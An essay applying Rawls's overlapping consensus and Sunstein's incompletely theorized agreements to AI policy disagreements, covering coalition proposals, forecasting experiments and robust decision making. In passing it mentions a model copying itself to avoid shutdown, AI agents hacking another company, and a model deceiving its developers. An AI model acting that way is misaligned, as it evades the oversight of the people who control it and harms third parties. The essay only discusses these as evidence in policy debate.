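Rawls also argues that an agreement on justice is "not an effective agreement at all" unless people agree on how to tell whether an institution satisfies its principles. Suppose citizens agree that everyone should have a fair opportunity to get a good job. One judges the schools by exam results, another by what former pupils earn, and another by scripture. They have no way to settle whether the schools are fair, and each may suspect the others of choosing the measure that suits them.

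Rawls says that citizens arguing about justice in public should rely on common sense and on the methods and conclusions of science "when these are not controversial". He wants people who lose an argument to be able to see that the winning reasons were sound, and does not mean that religion and philosophy are false or unimportant. He thinks utilitarian calculation would not serve this purpose, even if everyone accepted utilitarianism, because the calculations would be so speculative and complex that citizens with conflicting interests would distrust one another's results.

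Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are speculative in this way. The answers in the AI Impacts survey varied so widely that none counts as an uncontroversial conclusion of science. By Rawls's standard, two people could both accept that governments must protect citizens from catastrophe and still have no effective agreement about AI. They would do better with a rule that depends on simpler facts, such as whether a company filed a report on time.

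### Whether a modus vivendi is enough

Several philosophers think Rawls dismissed the modus vivendi too quickly. John Gray believes that there are many good ways to live, that they conflict, and that no theory can rank them all. He concludes that people should give up on consensus about justice and look for terms on which they can live together in peace. David McCabe defends liberal institutions as a compromise that people with very different values can each regard as good enough, even if some would prefer a less liberal society. Fabian Wendt argues that peace is itself morally valuable, so a person can have moral reasons to accept an arrangement they think is unjust.

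*Modus Vivendi, Consensus, and (Realist) Liberal Legitimacy* (Rossi 2010) quotes the political theorist John Horton, who calls a modus vivendi "a mix of morality and power". Horton thinks it sometimes matters more that everyone sees a law as a rough compromise, in which all sides gained and gave up something, than that the law emerged from principled deliberation.

Rossi also quotes a more exact definition by the philosopher Gerald Gaus. An agreement between two parties is a modus vivendi if it serves the interests or values of both, gives neither everything it wants, and divides the gains according to their relative power. Each must also keep to it only because it is the best deal they can get, or because seeking a better one would not be worth the effort. Suppose a developer wants no testing law, a safety group wants licensing, and they settle on compulsory tests by a firm the developer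 chooses. If the developer later gained influence, it could try to weaken the law, but it might decide that reopening it would take too much effort or might lead to a worse version. A modus vivendi in Gaus's sense can therefore outlast small shifts of power, which makes it more stable than Rawls's treaty appears to be.

Vanini, in *Pluralism as It Is, Pluralism as It Should Be*, argues that Rawls designed his picture of the modus vivendi as a foil for his own theory. Vanini proposes a different modus vivendi, which depends on compromise. People may accept it for any reason, moral or prudential, as long as they are willing to compromise. Vanini calls the result "light stability" and thinks it is enough to preserve order.

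Rossi replies to those who think a government is legitimate only if its citizens can freely accept it. They care about free acceptance because they value freedom and equality, which bargaining without moral limits may not respect. Rossi argues that any significant loosening of Rawls's restrictions turns an overlapping consensus into a modus vivendi. This is a problem for people who base legitimacy on consent, but much less so for someone like Gray, who values a modus vivendi for the peace it brings.

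The defenders are right that people can compromise for moral reasons. But a love of peace protects the weaker party only while breaking the agreement would lead to a fight. A group strong enough to get its way without a fight can break the agreement and still have peace.

### Supporting a law for reasons others do not share

Gaus and Kevin Vallier disagree with Rawls about how citizens should justify laws to each other. Rawls lets people reach the political conception from different doctrines, but he expects them to argue about fundamental questions in terms that others can share. Gaus and Vallier think shared terms are unnecessary. In their convergence theories of public justification, a law is justified if each person has sufficient reason to accept it by their own standards. Other people need to understand why that reason counts for that person, but they don't have to find it convincing.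 A Catholic who supports a welfare law because of papal teaching would not also need a secular argument.

People's private reasons can also count against a law. In Gaus's version, everyone ranks the proposals and the option of having no law, and a proposal is eligible only if everyone, after reasonable reflection, prefers it to no law. Suppose Ann fears extinction from AI, Ben fears overregulation, and they are considering a disclosure law, compulsory testing and a licensing system. Ann ranks licensing first, then testing, then disclosure, and no law last. Ben prefers disclosure to no law, but prefers no law to testing or licensing. Only the disclosure law is eligible, although Ann likes it least of the three. If Ann then decides that a disclosure law would be worse than no law, because legislators would treat the problem as solved, no proposal is eligible. The theory gives people with strong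 objections great power, and Gaus accepted that it tends to favor limited government.

A follower of Rawls could reply that people will find it hard to trust reasons they do not share. Rawls wanted citizens to be able to see publicly that political arguments are sound, and Ben cannot check an argument that starts from premises he rejects. This matters less if everyone can observe what the law does, because Ben can then judge the law without judging Ann's motives. The problem grows when someone has to interpret or amend the law and its supporters have no common reasons to work from.

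### Rawls and Sunstein compared

Both Rawls and Sunstein want people to cooperate without first settling their deepest disagreements. The online Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) compares the two and calls Sunstein's idea "related but different". They differ mainly in where they look for agreement. Sunstein's judges move toward particulars, whereas Rawls thinks that the conflicts in a divided society force philosophers toward more abstract conceptions of justice. Citizens who disagree about a subsidy for church schools may all accept that everyone is entitled to liberty of conscience. Or they may agree that the subsidy is unlawful but disagree about what liberty of conscience means.

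Rawls also demands more than Sunstein of the people who agree. One of Sunstein's judges could vote to keep *Roe* purely out of respect for precedent, even if that judge would have voted differently had more of the court shared the judge's views. Rawls requires people to support an agreement for moral reasons and to keep supporting it if power shifts. Few agreements meet this standard, far fewer than meet Sunstein's, but those that do should last, whereas meeting Sunstein's standard gives no assurance that an agreement will last beyond the case at hand.

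The contrast is only partial, since Sunstein's idea also covers agreement on abstractions. Rawls suspects that many citizens, perhaps most, accept their political principles without connecting them to the rest of what they believe, so they have not fully theorized them either. A political system can also combine the two kinds of agreement, with citizens sharing constitutional principles, as Rawls hoped, and relying on Sunstein's narrower agreements for the many statutes and cases that those principles do not settle.

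### Whether a statute can have an overlapping consensus

Strictly speaking, Rawls's idea does not apply to an AI statute. An overlapping consensus is agreement on a conception of justice for a society's "basic structure", meaning its main political, social and economic institutions and how they fit together. The rules for public argument in Rawls's later work cover only constitutional essentials, such as which rights a constitution should contain, and matters of basic justice. He thought that most environmental statutes and laws to preserve plant and animal species fall outside these categories. Rawls therefore did not think a society needed an overlapping consensus on endangered species law, which is Sunstein's model of agreement. Citizens can accept a constitution and still think many of the laws made under it are poorly justified. Rawls says that within the constitutional framework, a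 convergence of interests may often be enough.

The risk that a loss of control over AI would destroy the basic structure does not by itself make AI an exception. Nuclear weapons could destroy it too, and Rawls lists their use among the controversial questions that have to remain in ordinary politics. A principle behind the statute is a more promising candidate for an overlapping consensus, for example that no company may expose the public to a serious risk of death without the public's consent. People with many different moral outlooks could accept this as a requirement of justice, though they would still disagree about whether a particular AI model creates such a risk.

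Rawls also warns against a conception of justice that is "political in the wrong way", meaning one tailored to win over existing interests and doctrines. This would be a poor way to decide what rights people have, but it is a normal way to draft a bill, and nothing in his theory rules it out for an ordinary statute.

"Overlapping consensus" therefore has to mean something looser when applied to a statute. A law has an overlapping consensus in this sense if people with different moral outlooks each support it because they think it is right, and would keep it if their own side gained the power to repeal it. They could still want more than the law requires. Someone who fears extinction might win a majority and replace a disclosure law with a much stricter one. They would still pass the power-shift test if the new law required disclosure, unless the original bargain included a promise to go no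 further.

The same law can have both principled and strategic supporters. Some people may support a disclosure law because they think disclosure is right, while a company supports it only to avoid a stricter law. For the company, the agreement is a modus vivendi, and if the threat of the stricter law disappears, the others may have to defend the disclosure law without the company.

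## Proposals to build AI policy on agreement without shared reasons

In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, who work on AI policy, proposed using Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements to bring together two groups of researchers. One group focused on harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination, and the other on what far more capable systems might do later. Several people had tried to reconcile the groups before, usually by looking for projects both could support.

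### Earlier attempts at reconciliation

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) calls the two groups "presentists" and "futurists". He notes that both can start from the principle that all lives count equally. People who hold this principle will object to software that leads judges to give Black defendants longer sentences, but those who extend it to future people may decide that this software matters less than a technology that could end humanity.

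Baum leaves the argument unresolved and wants both groups to stop opposing each other and to win over AI researchers who leave the effects on society to somebody else. Research on preventing unintended harm would serve both groups, since much of it applies to both present and future systems. Near-term regulation would also serve both, because officials would gain expertise they could use later. Baum also takes up a suggestion that lawmakers use general wording, such as "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society", so that a law remains relevant as the technology changes. Agreement on such wording would be incompletely specified, and somebody would still have to decide which design is more beneficial.

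In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that people were wrong to see the two sets of concerns as disconnected.

Other scholars applied Rawls's overlapping consensus to cooperation between cultures. The philosopher Charles Taylor argued in 1996 that Western philosophy and Buddhism can support the same human rights, although they differ greatly on the importance of the individual. Critics worried that norms acceptable to every culture would be too thin to guide anyone, or too fragile to last. Defenders replied that a norm is more robust when it has several independent justifications. The Beijing AI Principles of 2019 give each side some support, because they endorse privacy, dignity and fairness, as Western documents do, but countries can still disagree about how much privacy to give up for security.

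### The argument of Stix and Maas

Stix and Maas leave aside which group is right about AI. They assume that experts influence policy more when they present a united front, and they worry that lawmakers will treat a divided field as a set of competing interest groups. They also think time is short, because early ways of describing AI, such as calling it an arms race, will become harder to change.

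Stix and Maas support this with three historical cases. In 2003 Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley argued publicly about what nanotechnology could do, and the debate left the public with a caricature of the field. Stix and Maas think nanotechnologists therefore missed a chance to influence policy. Biologists did better in 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California to set shared standards for recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different sources. In the 1950s and 1960s, a community of technical and social scientists opposed anti-ballistic missile systems. They agreed on concrete goals, built links with officials and Soviet scientists, and contributed to the 1972 treaty limiting such systems.

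These cases suggest that experts gain from cooperating, but they are weaker evidence that experts gain from cooperating without shared reasons. The missile scientists persuaded officials partly by teaching them a new understanding of nuclear deterrence, so the agreement covered much more than policy. Their success was also not permanent, since the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

According to Stix and Maas, the two AI groups disagree partly because they interpret the same evidence differently. When a present-day system pursues the wrong goal, some researchers see a small-scale version of a future loss of control, while others think it is weak evidence about future systems. Another reason is that some people doubt whether rules written now will still matter once the technology has changed. Stix and Maas think people often exaggerate these obstacles. For example, surveillance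 or mass unemployment caused by today's AI could leave a society less able to cope with more powerful systems.

Where disagreement remains, Stix and Maas would put theory aside under two conditions. The dispute must be intractable, either because nothing is likely to settle it soon or because the parties lack the time to work through it. The parties must also share an urgent practical problem. Stix and Maas apply this to scientific uncertainty as well as to ethics, especially where nobody knows how to get the information that would settle the question. This extends Sunstein's idea considerably, and they offer little argument for it.

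They suggest four areas where the groups could agree:

- **Publication of research.** Both groups could want researchers to think harder about misuse before they publish, one because of crime and misinformation, the other because openness might eventually spread dangerous capabilities.
- **Military AI.** Activists and lawyers from both groups had already worked together on international rules.
- **Public debate.** AI-generated disinformation harms people now, and it could also leave a society less able to make sound decisions about later dangers.
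- **Personal autonomy.** Limits on covert manipulation would protect today's citizens and also make it harder for some future government to lock in its values permanently.

None of these is exactly the current package of developer transparency, incident reporting and testing. The fourth includes transparency, but for those who use AI to manipulate people, not those who train the most capable models. Stix and Maas mention safety tests only in passing, when they use a certification scheme to illustrate how concrete an agreement should be. They did not predict the later package, though their method could be applied to it.

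### Where they expected agreements to fail

Stix and Maas concede that such agreements may be brittle. People who have not examined their disagreement may not know which future question will end their cooperation. The international AI summits show how quickly official support can disappear. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, contrasts two American speeches. In 2023 Kamala Harris said governments should address the whole range of risks, from threats to individuals to threats to humanity, which covered both groups' concerns. At the Paris summit in 2025, J.D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. A change of government caused this reversal, whereas Stix and Maas were mainly worried about changes in AI and its effects.

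Stix and Maas also describe these agreements as stopgaps. People eventually need to return to the deeper questions, and a hasty agreement on one policy could end a conversation that would have led them to a better one. Anthropic accepts something like this when it calls its transparency proposal a first step. But long discussions can also delay action. After the US Senate held nine "insight forums" on AI, Kak and Myers West, who direct the AI Now Institute, called them a "stalling tactic" and said that a long list of proposals could not replace enforceable law. Stix and Maas acknowledge that their case depends on a judgment that AI policy is urgent. Someone who expects advanced AI only in fifty years could reasonably say that there is time to settle the deeper questions first.

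Their third worry, that agreement will collapse into vague principles, has the most later evidence behind it. They thought the worst result would be agreement on "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", because it would give no one a concrete duty and would discourage people from examining their differences. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes the summit's leaked draft statement as vague and without firm commitments. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) compares international AI governance documents and identifies a pattern of "same terminology, different values" that makes it harder for governments to recognize each other's rules. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), many participants said that widely used AI ethics frameworks fail outside the culture that produced them, because the frameworks' ideas of harm and fairness carry local assumptions.

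A short text can still be useful if its purpose is to show how many people are worried. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) discusses "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement from July 2026 signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates. Four sentences leave little room to say who must do what, which may be one reason so many people could sign it.

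### Ball and Kokotajlo on transparency

When Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote their proposal in October 2024, they still disagreed about California's SB 1047, but they agreed that AI's future was deeply uncertain and that a few companies knew much more about it than anyone else. They expected that a poorly informed public would either pass harmful laws or fail to act when it should. A critic of regulation would probably worry more about the first mistake and a supporter more about the second, but both have reason to want the companies to share what they know.

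Each measure is more modest than it could have been. A company would announce that a model had reached a major new capability without explaining how, and the government's AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company. Companies would publish the goals they train models to follow so that users could distinguish intended from unintended behavior, outsiders could find mistakes, and citizens could know what principles guide systems they depend on. Companies would also publish their safety arguments, but could redact them first. For whistleblowers, Ball and Kokotajlo started from the protections in SB 1047, a part of the bill they both liked, without settling whether the bill should have passed. They also left open whether the four measures should be law or voluntary commitments.

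Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* later described a growing coalition for transparency that included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Ball and Kokotajlo each developed further proposals. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which Ball wrote before he joined the White House science office, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers as companies instead of particular models or uses. Kokotajlo has since discussed a new scenario, *AI 2040*, with Lawfare. Its "Plan A" depends on a US–China deal that neither country would have to take on trust, and it raises the question of who should be able to observe data centers in real time, a much more demanding form of transparency than a redacted document.

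### The common-ground statement

Kokotajlo also helped write the November 2025 essay on common ground between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, brought the two groups together and wrote the first draft, which the others revised until they were satisfied it represented their views. Kapoor and colleagues set out eleven points of agreement and recorded many of their reservations in the text or footnotes. The table lists the main points of agreement relevant to forecasts and policy.

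| Subject | What both groups signed | What Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen added or withheld | What Narayanan and Kapoor added or withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Some benchmarks are important evidence of how close AI research is to automation | High scores do not show that a job will be easy to automate |
| Everyday tasks | In 2029 AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably | Such flaws will probably disappear within ten years | They will probably last much longer |
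| Strong AGI | It will probably not arrive before 2029 | They agree "only barely" | They do not expect it any time soon |
| Size of the effects | At least as large as those of the internet | Something more important than any earlier technology will follow very quickly | Adoption will be gradual and leave people plenty to do |
| Critical systems | Current AI should not control data centers, nuclear weapons or government decisions | Handing over some decisions may make sense after rigorous proof of safety | No separate reservation |
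| Oversight | Required disclosure, independent audits, whistleblower protection and safe harbors for outside researchers | No separate reservation | No separate reservation |
| Government expertise | Governments should be able to track and help evaluate AI | No separate reservation | No separate reservation |
| Economic use | Spreading AI through the economy is generally good | No separate reservation | No separate reservation |

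Most of the reservations concern forecasts, and none concern oversight or government expertise. This is what Stix and Maas would have hoped for, but the essay leaves open which developers the oversight rules should cover, who should choose the auditors and what should happen if an audit goes badly. It also does not call for licenses, a pause or limits on computing power.

Both groups also expected the world of early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025, so they were choosing policies for a period about which they mostly agreed. That makes the essay weaker evidence that people can agree on policy despite opposed forecasts, although both groups do say the measures make sense in any plausible future. Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen each pushed back their median date for strong AGI by two to four years. This brought them slightly closer to Narayanan and Kapoor,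 but new evidence could just as easily move them the other way.

### Consensus on how to measure

Rishi Bommasani wants AI researchers to seek agreement on the science itself. He distinguishes producing evidence, synthesizing it and forming a consensus about it, and argues that AI policy has no established process for forming a consensus. He proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, take on this role because it attracts researchers from across the field and policymakers would respect its reputation. It could begin with a standing working group, a special track for papers, or debates with surveys before and after.

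Bommasani's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations established in 1988. IPCC authors reach agreement through repeated discussion, not voting. If they cannot agree, they use standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods and may describe competing interpretations. Governments edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the evidence. Bommasani also reports the criticism that seeking consensus can lead the IPCC to concentrate on expected outcomes and play down extreme ones. This matters a great deal for AI because experts disagree most about its extreme risks.

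Bommasani anticipates the objection that AI researchers are too divided, and replies that climate scientists once disagreed vehemently too. He also argues that people who rank near-term and long-term risks differently can still support better ways of measuring AI, or agree on a procedure for reducing their uncertainty. For example, experts disagree about how much danger openly released models add beyond what people could already do without them, but many accept that this added danger is the right thing to measure.

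This is a plausible place to look for agreement, and there is a formal case for it too, but choosing a measurement can be as contentious as choosing a policy. Bommasani's example is the threshold at which a law applies. Many rules have set it by the amount of computation used to train a model, such as $10^{26}$ operations in a Biden administration order. Some researchers defend this measure, some think it a poor guide to risk, and others would use it only alongside other measures. A company just below the threshold has an interest in which view prevails. In the common-ground statement, both groups expected benchmark scores to rise but disagreed about what high scores would mean. A shared test will therefore bring them closer only if they also agree beforehand on how to interpret the result, which is presumably why they are developing new metrics together.

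### More recent proposals

In 2026, Predd and colleagues, writing for the research organization RAND, called on strategists to turn polarized debates about advanced AI into work on specific plans. They think people need international stability and institutions that let them live alongside AI while keeping meaningful control over their own lives. Someone who expects a sudden loss of control and someone who expects gradual dependence on machines could both want this, but they could still disagree later about what counts as "meaningful" control.

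*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) offers "People-Centered and AI for Good" as a basis for global agreement. Almost no government would object to that phrase, so agreeing to it would commit a government to very little. The proposed procedure, which combines scientific assessment with dialogue at several levels, is more useful because countries could take part in a joint assessment before agreeing on what being people-centered requires.

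*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has drawn support from the political left and right and from religious groups, and its demands are specific. SpaceWar reports that they include mandatory labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. Supporters could back the personhood ban for different reasons and still agree on whether a legislature had passed it. A religious supporter might believe that only humans have souls, while a union might worry that companies would otherwise blame their machines for injuries at work.

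## Whether the idea carries over from moral to factual disagreement

The union's reason for denying AI legal personhood is a prediction that events could prove wrong, whereas no event could disprove the religious supporter's belief about souls. Sunstein had mainly beliefs like the religious supporter's in mind, and Stix and Maas extended his idea to factual predictions with little argument. How much this matters for AI policy depends on how much of the dispute over AI is about facts.

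### What the two sides disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the answer in the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, many of them with scientists and technologists. They used episodes 1 to 493, released between April 2018 and March 2026, except for two they could not obtain. Two language models separately summarized what each guest said about AI's risks and broke the arguments into premises and conclusions. A third model compared their work and made the final decision. The models sorted the premises into five types: factual (about the present or past), forecast (about the future), causal (about what leads to what), evaluative (about what is good or bad) and definitional (about what a word covers). They also supplied unstated premises that a guest's argument needed.

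For existential risk, the models paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. In 82% of them, the two conclusions were inconsistent. The models then looked for the claims on which each pair conflicted, and called a conflict a "root" if it did not depend on any other conflict.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. Their three root disagreements are about whether superintelligence will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could defeat rogue ones, and whether the countermeasures people found for earlier technologies are evidence about a danger that allows no second chance. They also disagree about whether AI will become safer as it improves, as jet engines did, but according to the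 models' analysis, this conflict would disappear if the two men agreed on whether superintelligence will arrive gradually.

| Type of premise | Example from the existential-risk debate | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Good AI systems can stop rogue ones | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | Countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough | 38.6% | 19.0% |
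| Evaluative | Extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions account for nearly all the rest. If "factual" includes causes and forecasts, as it does in everyday speech, about 85% of the root disagreements were factual. But the guests made many claims about present and past facts and fairly rarely disagreed about them. They disagreed much more often about causes and forecasts, which nobody can simply look up.

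Values played a greater role in the debate about AI companions, though the difference was not statistically significant. This part of the study is small, with 36 optimistic conclusions and 29 pessimistic ones. Causal questions were still the most common root of disagreement, at 42.3%, but values made up about a third of all the conflicts, and forecasts were no more prominent than their share of the premises would predict. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a companion-chatbot company, said that conversational AI can reduce loneliness and that developers can measure the improvement. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the measurements, but he thought real human company was better and that a lonely person who felt better after talking to a machine had still missed something.

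All of this comes from one podcast, whose host likes technical questions. The guests were discussing how dangerous AI is, and values might matter more if they had to say how much danger is worth accepting to get new medicines. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but these came from the same 30 summaries the students had used to criticize an earlier version of the system. The students also did not check the models' decisions about which disagreements were roots.

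The study also covers only the reasoning people expressed. Someone who dislikes technology companies may talk about loss of control instead because it sounds more respectable. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method recovers unstated values, and the models had to supply 42.5% of the evaluative premises. That helps with values a guest took for granted, but is less likely to help with those they wanted to hide.

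The five types also have no proper place for disputes about what counts as evidence, as Koçak and colleagues acknowledge. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen dismisses arguments that AI could cause human extinction partly because nobody can test them, and he holds that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof. The models coded this principle as evaluative. It is hardly a moral view, but no experiment could refute it either. People who disagree about standards of evidence can draw opposite conclusions from the same test result, so this part of the AI dispute is closer to the conflicts of principle that Sunstein had in mind.

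### The argument for carrying it over

Sunstein's reasoning can be restated for people who disagree about facts, using the rule that developers must report certain incidents within 15 days.

People can want the same rule even when they disagree about morals or facts, and Sunstein's examples include both kinds of disagreement. Some supporters of laws protecting labor unions value unions as democratic bodies, and some think unions protect basic rights. Others think unions are necessary for industrial peace, which is a causal claim that an economist could test. People who want to protect endangered species for the sake of medicines or stable ecosystems are also making factual claims about nature. Sunstein did not ask, however, whether factual disagreement works differently from moral disagreement.

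The dispute must also last past the time when people have to decide. Sunstein wants people to be able to agree where they need to, without having to settle questions on which they can't agree. If a week of research would show how dangerous a model is, a legislature should wait for the results.

People must be able to tell whether a company has followed the rule without first settling the dispute. The 15-day deadline meets this condition, unlike a duty to take "reasonable care". Rawls had a similar reason for saying that an agreement on justice needs shared rules of evidence.

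Each supporter must also prefer the rule to having no rule, given their own beliefs. This is easy to check by asking them, but their support could still be spurious unanimity, in which differences in belief and differences in values cancel out.

If all of this is true of the reporting rule, its supporters have much the same reason as Sunstein's judges to agree on a rule and leave the larger question open. None of these steps depends on the disagreement being moral. But facts differ from values in several ways that could undermine the agreement or make it unwise to leave the reasons unstated.

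### Facts can be settled

People can argue indefinitely about a moral question, such as whether a snail has a right to exist, but a forecast can usually be checked by a certain date. Suppose two legislators support a law, one because she expects AI to escape human control within five years and the other because he expects a series of ordinary product failures. In five years they will know more, and one of them may have lost the reason for supporting the law. Their agreement could end in a way that one between a Kantian and a utilitarian would not.

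This objection assumes that the facts will be known in time to matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an experiment from April and May 2023 that gives some reason to doubt this. The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI, all of them experts in the field, and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters. At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median skeptic gave 0.10%. Over eight weeks they read, wrote forecasts and argued online and on video calls, with the median skeptic working for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. At the end, the concerned group's median was 20% and the skeptics' was 0.12%, and many participants did not attribute the changes in their estimates to the arguments. Each group could summarize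 the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why they still disagreed.

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do the most to change their minds. One of the strongest was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Yet the institute expected the answer to one of its best questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. Much of the disagreement was about later events, and legislatures cannot wait to find out who is right. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

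The experiment was small, and the institute recruited its concerned participants through its funder and the effective altruism community, where worry about AI is common. Several answers together might close more of the gap than any single one. The skeptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory. The 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company is closer to such a demonstration than anything they could have seen in 2023, so the evidence may change more minds than the arguments did.

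An agreement that ends because of new evidence has not necessarily failed. If years of incident reports showed that a rule prevented nothing, its supporters should want to repeal it. Sunstein counts openness to new facts among the advantages of leaving theory incomplete. The reporting rule also produces evidence, so part of its benefit is its value of information, meaning how much better people can expect their decisions to be with that evidence than without it.

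### Correcting someone is not disrespectful

Sunstein's judges leave one another's deepest convictions alone partly out of respect. Extending this courtesy to a mistake in arithmetic would be odd. If Ben thinks Ann's estimate is too high because she misread a study, telling her so is not an insult, and keeping quiet might be condescending. Sunstein makes an exception for demonstrable errors of fact.

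Most disagreement about AI risk does not involve errors that anyone can demonstrate. The Forecasting Research Institute found, for example, that its skeptical and concerned participants often started from different assumptions about the world. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought rapid human extinction was unlikely. The concerned participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and expected people to do badly once AI was much more capable than they were. They were also more willing than the skeptics to trust arguments with many steps.

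A difference in outlook is a reason to be polite about other people's forecasts and perhaps humble about one's own, but it is a poor reason not to discuss them. A Catholic judge who gave up the belief that a fetus is a human being might have to rethink much of her life, whereas most people could lower a risk estimate from 10% to 5% without changing who they are. The practical advantages of avoiding deep disputes, such as saving time and keeping the peace, carry over to AI policy fairly well, but the advantage of showing respect mostly does not.

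Koçak and colleagues worry that disagreements now about forecasts and causes may harden into conflicts over identity. People would then hear a correction as an attack on their side. Sunstein's advice to avoid the subject would become more useful, but the public would already have lost a good deal.

### Probabilities decide how much to do

Two people can both want a safety measure but disagree widely about how much it is worth. Suppose a measure would cut the chance of a $100 billion accident by a tenth. Ann thinks the accident has a 20% chance of happening, so the measure is worth $2 billion to her (20% × 10% × $100 billion). Ben thinks the chance is 1%, so it is worth $100 million to him. Both will vote for the measure if it costs $50 million, but only Ann will if it costs $500 million.

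Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues (2014), in *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, a World Bank paper, work through a similar problem for New Orleans. They put the cost of protecting the city against category 5 hurricanes, the strongest kind, at about $20 billion. If such a storm hits the city in one year out of 500 on average, and they discount future benefits by 3% a year, the protection is worth about $6 billion, far less than it costs. If climate change and sinking land made such floods five times as likely over the century, it would be worth $23 billion. At a discount rate of 7%, it would be worth only $2.4 billion even with the higher probability. Whether the protection is worth its cost therefore depends on a probability that scientists dispute and on a discount rate that is partly an ethical choice.

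The example also shows that moral disagreements raise the same difficulty. Someone who thinks a species has rights will give up more to save it than someone who merely hopes it will yield a medicine, and the sentencing commissioners had to agree on the length of sentences as well as on whether to punish. People often agree on an amount without agreeing on the estimate behind it. In 2008, water managers in Copenhagen designed their drains for 70% more runoff than the city then had, though they had not calculated that figure precisely. Kalra and colleagues explain that extra capacity cost little at the design stage and would have been expensive to add later, so it made sense to err on the side of pessimism.

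For AI, this means that people with different estimates of the risk should find it easiest to agree on measures that do little harm if they prove excessive. Publishing a safety document probably fits this description for a company that already has one, but delaying every new model by a year does not, and agreement on such a delay would depend heavily on what its supporters believed about the risk.

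### Other people's reasons are evidence

Someone who keeps quiet about the reasons for a risk estimate may be withholding information her colleagues do not have. This is less likely when a Kantian judge keeps quiet about Kant, because a utilitarian colleague has probably heard the argument before.

Suppose Ann and Ben each think there is a 10% chance that a new model is deceiving its developers. Ann then sees the result of an internal test, and Ben independently sees the result of a different one. Each result is three times as likely if the model is deceptive as if it is honest, so both estimates rise to 25%. If they showed each other what they had seen, both estimates would rise to 50%. At 25% they might both be satisfied with a reporting rule, while at 50% they might both want to stop the release. By agreeing on the rule without discussing their reasons, they would settle for a weaker measure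 than either would want with all the evidence.

This is the most serious of the four objections, because leaving reasons unstated helps Sunstein's judges but can hurt people who disagree about facts. How much it hurts them depends on whether the others already know what is left unsaid. The forecasters who exchanged arguments for eight weeks barely changed their forecasts, which suggests that people who already know the public debate gain little from hearing it again. Sharing private evidence could help more, and much of that evidence is inside AI companies. A coalition that agrees on disclosure and whistleblower protection is at least agreeing to bring some of it out.

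An agreement on a law can be incompletely theorized because the law does not state a risk estimate, even if its supporters argue about the estimate in every hearing. Sunstein asks for reticence mainly from judges, and legislators can leave their estimates out of the statute and still publish them.

### Robust decision making

People who plan dams, drains and power stations have a method for reaching agreement when they cannot agree on the facts. Robert Lempert of RAND and his colleagues developed this method, called robust decision making, for choices with long-term consequences under "deep uncertainty". Kalra and colleagues, including Lempert, use that term for cases where people do not know or cannot agree on how the main forces work, how likely the outcomes are, or how much each outcome matters.

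Planners conventionally agree on assumptions first and then calculate which option is best. This invites trouble, because anyone who can see which assumption favors their preferred option will press for that assumption. Robust decision making reverses the order:

1. The people involved and their analysts list their goals, the options, and the facts they are unsure about.
2. The analysts use computer models to see how each option would perform in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, including the ones that each participant expects.
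3. They look for the conditions in which each option fails. If someone can think of a better option, they return to the beginning and include it.
4. The participants compare the remaining options and decide how much they would pay, or give up, to avoid the failures.

An invented example in the paper shows how this can produce agreement. Four experts advising a local government on a forest disagree about future rainfall and demand for timber. One of three plans does best if the future resembles the past, but in a future with heavy rain it scores five points below the best plan. Analysts call this shortfall the plan's regret. The other two plans never score more than one point below the best. The experts could therefore reject the first plan without deciding who is right about the rain.

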